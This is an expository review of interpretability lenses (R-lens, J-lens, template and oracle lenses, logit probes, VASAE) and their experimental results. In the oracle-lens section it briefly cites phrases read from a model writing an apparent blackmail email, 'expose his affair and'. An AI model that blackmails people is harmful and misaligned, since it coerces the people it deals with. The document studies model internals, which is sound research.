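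The R-lens is a J-lens with a different backward pass, the calculation that works back from the target layer to the layer being read. The model's activations and outputs stay the same. The change comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that assigns each part of a network a share of the output. It uses three rules:

- The lens treats the scale of each normalization step as a constant.
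- The nonlinear function in many MLP blocks is $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The lens treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant, so the slope is $\sigma(z)$.
- Where an MLP block multiplies two quantities $g$ and $u$, each receives half the credit. With ordinary derivatives, each would receive credit for the whole product, and the total would be $2gu$.

A less exact derivative could make a better lens because an exact derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, while the presence of a concept is usually a large change. At $z = -2$, the function $z\,\sigma(z)$ has a value of about −0.24. The ratio of output to input is therefore 0.12, but the derivative is −0.09, so the two have opposite signs. Mismatches like this can accumulate over dozens of layers, and they affect early layers most because the backward pass reaches them last.

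The post's examples show large differences between the R-lens and the J-lens. In a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, and the J-lens in layer 14. At "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, the R-lens shows "basketball" in layer 4 instead of layer 20. At "Verona", it ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000. Across five sets of prompts similar to those in the J-lens paper, the R-lens found more intermediates in every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters).

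The vector for "sushi" may be close to the one for "Japan" only because the words often occur together. If so, the model may not have looked up a country by layer 2. The post therefore includes an ablation on 30 two-hop questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction for the bridge at the prompt's second-to-last token reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The exceptions were two smaller models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers. This is good evidence that the R-lens finds something the models use, though 30 questions is a small sample.

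For some of the models, the researchers also tried several values of a constant in the backward pass. If they chose the best value on the same prompts they used for the comparison, the R-lens had an advantage the J-lens lacked.

The post's results make it likely that early layers look empty partly because of the J-lens itself, so the near-zero number of active J-lens vectors in Sonnet 4.5's early layers could be partly an artefact, although nobody has published an R-lens for that model. The post also calls the idea that early layers have nothing to show "clearly false", which is too strong as a general claim.

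The post also independently tests the J-lens, which found many intermediates in the open models, but later than the R-lens did. However, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the lens corrects for changes in coordinates between layers as the original paper claims. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't know whether small models have a comparable J-space. The failure could be due to the model or the lens.

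### Names that take several tokens

The R-lens still has only one vector per token, so it can't read out a name that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. The template lens can, because it builds each word's vector from the average activation just before that word. It multiplies the difference between this average and the overall average by the inverse covariance, which gives more weight to coordinates that vary little. Suppose the average activation before "photosynthesis" differs from the overall average by 5 in one coordinate and by 1 in another, and the variances of these coordinates are 100 and 1. The difference of 5 is only half a standard deviation, so it often occurs by chance. If we ignore the small constant in the formula, the template is $(0.05, 1)$, which points almost entirely along the second coordinate.

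To test the method, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 126 two-hop prompts whose bridge entities are one to four tokens long. They counted a bridge as found if it ranked in a lens's top ten. The template lens did slightly worse than the J-lens on single-token names. The J-lens's success rate fell sharply as names got longer, while the template lens's stayed roughly constant. Averaging the J-lens scores of a name's tokens didn't help.

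Swaps on 112 pairs of entities gave the same pattern. In one example, the model is asked for the nationality of the composer of "Swan Lake" and answers "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven template changes the answer to "German", and the reverse swap works on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" doesn't change either answer.

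These swaps test whether a template does more than recognize passages about composers. Exchanging two templates changes the answer, so their directions must overlap with something the model uses. The J-lens therefore misses Tchaikovsky because the tokenizer splits the name, and the same is probably true of other long names it shows only as fragments.

Tokenization can't explain why the J-lens fails to show most of the other variables. The character count in line wrapping, the past tense of a story and the number words in the failed swaps all have single-token names, so a larger vocabulary wouldn't help. It isn't clear which phrase one would add to the vocabulary for a loop variable or the first digit of a page range.

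Like the tuned lens, the template lens is based on correlations between activations and what comes next, and in early layers it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and gives the final answer. At the last layer, its top ten words included the model's actual next word only 67% of the time. A few irrelevant words appeared so often that they were removed from the vocabulary. Each template also requires a few hundred passages, so it is impractical to build one for every phrase a model might represent.

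### Describing an activation in phrases

The oracle lens generates its own phrases instead of using a fixed list. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 with two additional models, a reconstructor and an oracle. The reconstructor learns from existing templates to turn any phrase into a direction. The oracle receives an activation and proposes phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a non-negative weighted sum of its phrases' directions comes close to the activation.

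The paper's examples use ten four-token phrases. The phrases for the sign-off of an email about blackmail include "expose his affair and". Those for the line before a faulty Python function returns include "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug.

On average, the oracle's phrases explain 31% of the whitened variance at positions in the assistant's replies. This result is less impressive the more phrases the oracle can choose from. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about $10^{21}$ possible four-token phrases. If each one corresponded to a random direction in 2,880 dimensions, and we could search them all, the ten best would explain roughly a quarter of an arbitrary vector. No trained model could carry out that search, and the reconstructor's directions aren't random, so this calculation doesn't account for the 31%. But it shows that a random baseline for phrases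 would be useful, like the one for the J-space.

Some of the other 69% might still be put into words with more phrases, longer phrases or a more accurate reconstructor. The 31% may also include information that the reconstructor attaches to the phrases beyond what they seem to mean. For example, if the reconstructor learned that phrases with a certain rhythm tend to come near the end of a line, the oracle could use that rhythm to indicate a position.

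### Information in the scores

People using these lenses usually look at the highest-ranked words and ignore the exact scores. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information the scores contain. They showed three vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object, such as a grey rubber cube. They then trained linear probes on different parts of each model's computation to predict other facts about the image.

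These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The last column gives the average error in the number of objects other than the target:

| Input to the probe | Target's colour | Target's size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens at every layer, all forms of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 87% | 0.74 |
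| Tuned lens at every layer, top two tokens | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits, top two tokens | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Final logits, two tokens per layer of the model | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |

The two highest final logits, for "Yes" and "No", contain almost no information about the colour. But the tuned lens's scores for the same two tokens at every layer are enough to predict the colour 62% of the time. So the tuned lens preserves some information besides the answer it learns to predict. Two activations can both produce "Yes" as the top word but differ in how far "Yes" is ahead at each layer, and these differences can depend on the colour.

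The probe in the last row of the table receives as many numbers as the one for the tuned lens's top two tokens, but all of them come from the final output. It does better on colour, equally well on size and slightly worse on the count. Whether a property is decodable seems to depend partly on how many scores the probe receives. The colour result may also have a simpler explanation, because dozens of top logits could easily include those for words like "Blue".

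The question sometimes mentions the colour, as in "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?", and a probe could then recover it from the wording. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore compared properties that the question mentioned with those it didn't. The probes predicted both well above chance from a few dozen logits or fewer, but predicted the mentioned properties better.

The algebra of $W_U$ allows a complete list of logits to preserve the whole vector, and here a small part of the list is enough to recover several properties of an image that the answer doesn't mention. But a probe on the logits needs labelled examples, just like a probe on the residual stream, so it loses the main advantage of a vocabulary readout, which is that the researcher needn't know what to look for. The results also don't show that the models use a cube's size when they answer a question about its colour.

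### Giving SAE features token names during training

SAE features don't require labelled examples, but they come without names. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, try to provide names by changing how an SAE learns. For each feature direction $d_i$, they find the token whose input embedding $w_v$ is closest,

$$s_i = \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v),$$

and add a term to the training objective that rewards a high average $s_i$. After training, the closest token becomes the feature's name. The dictionary has as many features as the vocabulary has tokens, and at most 32 of them are active at a time.

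In GPT-2 small, 89–94% of the features in layers 0 to 10 have an $s_i$ above 0.8, and the SAE reconstructs activations about as well as a standard one. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a stronger reward for alignment, 92.8% of features pass the same threshold at layer 0, but few do at the last layer. Forcing every feature to equal a token embedding exactly made reconstruction worse.

This is compatible with the finding that token vectors account for only a small part of an activation. Nine out of ten features are close to tokens, and together they rebuild the activation, but at a cosine of 0.8 the token embedding accounts for only 64% of a feature's squared length. The other 36% can lie in any direction orthogonal to the embedding. That part could hold much of what the reconstruction needs, as the failure of exact embeddings suggests.

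Like the count of J-space features, the percentage doesn't account for how often each feature is active. Only 32 of the 50,257 features are active at once, so many may hardly ever be used. Training can move those features towards a token with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

As Zhang and colleagues make clear, a feature's name identifies the token whose input embedding is nearest to it. Even a feature for the end of a line would receive the name of the nearest token, and training would then pull it closer to that token. In their case studies, after they subtract each sentence's average feature activations, many of the remaining names are related to nearby words in the input. We would expect this from input embeddings, and it makes the names most useful for features that represent words the model has just read. One could test whether a name describes what a feature does by checking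 whether it predicts the effect of changing the feature better than the labels researchers assign to standard SAE features after training.
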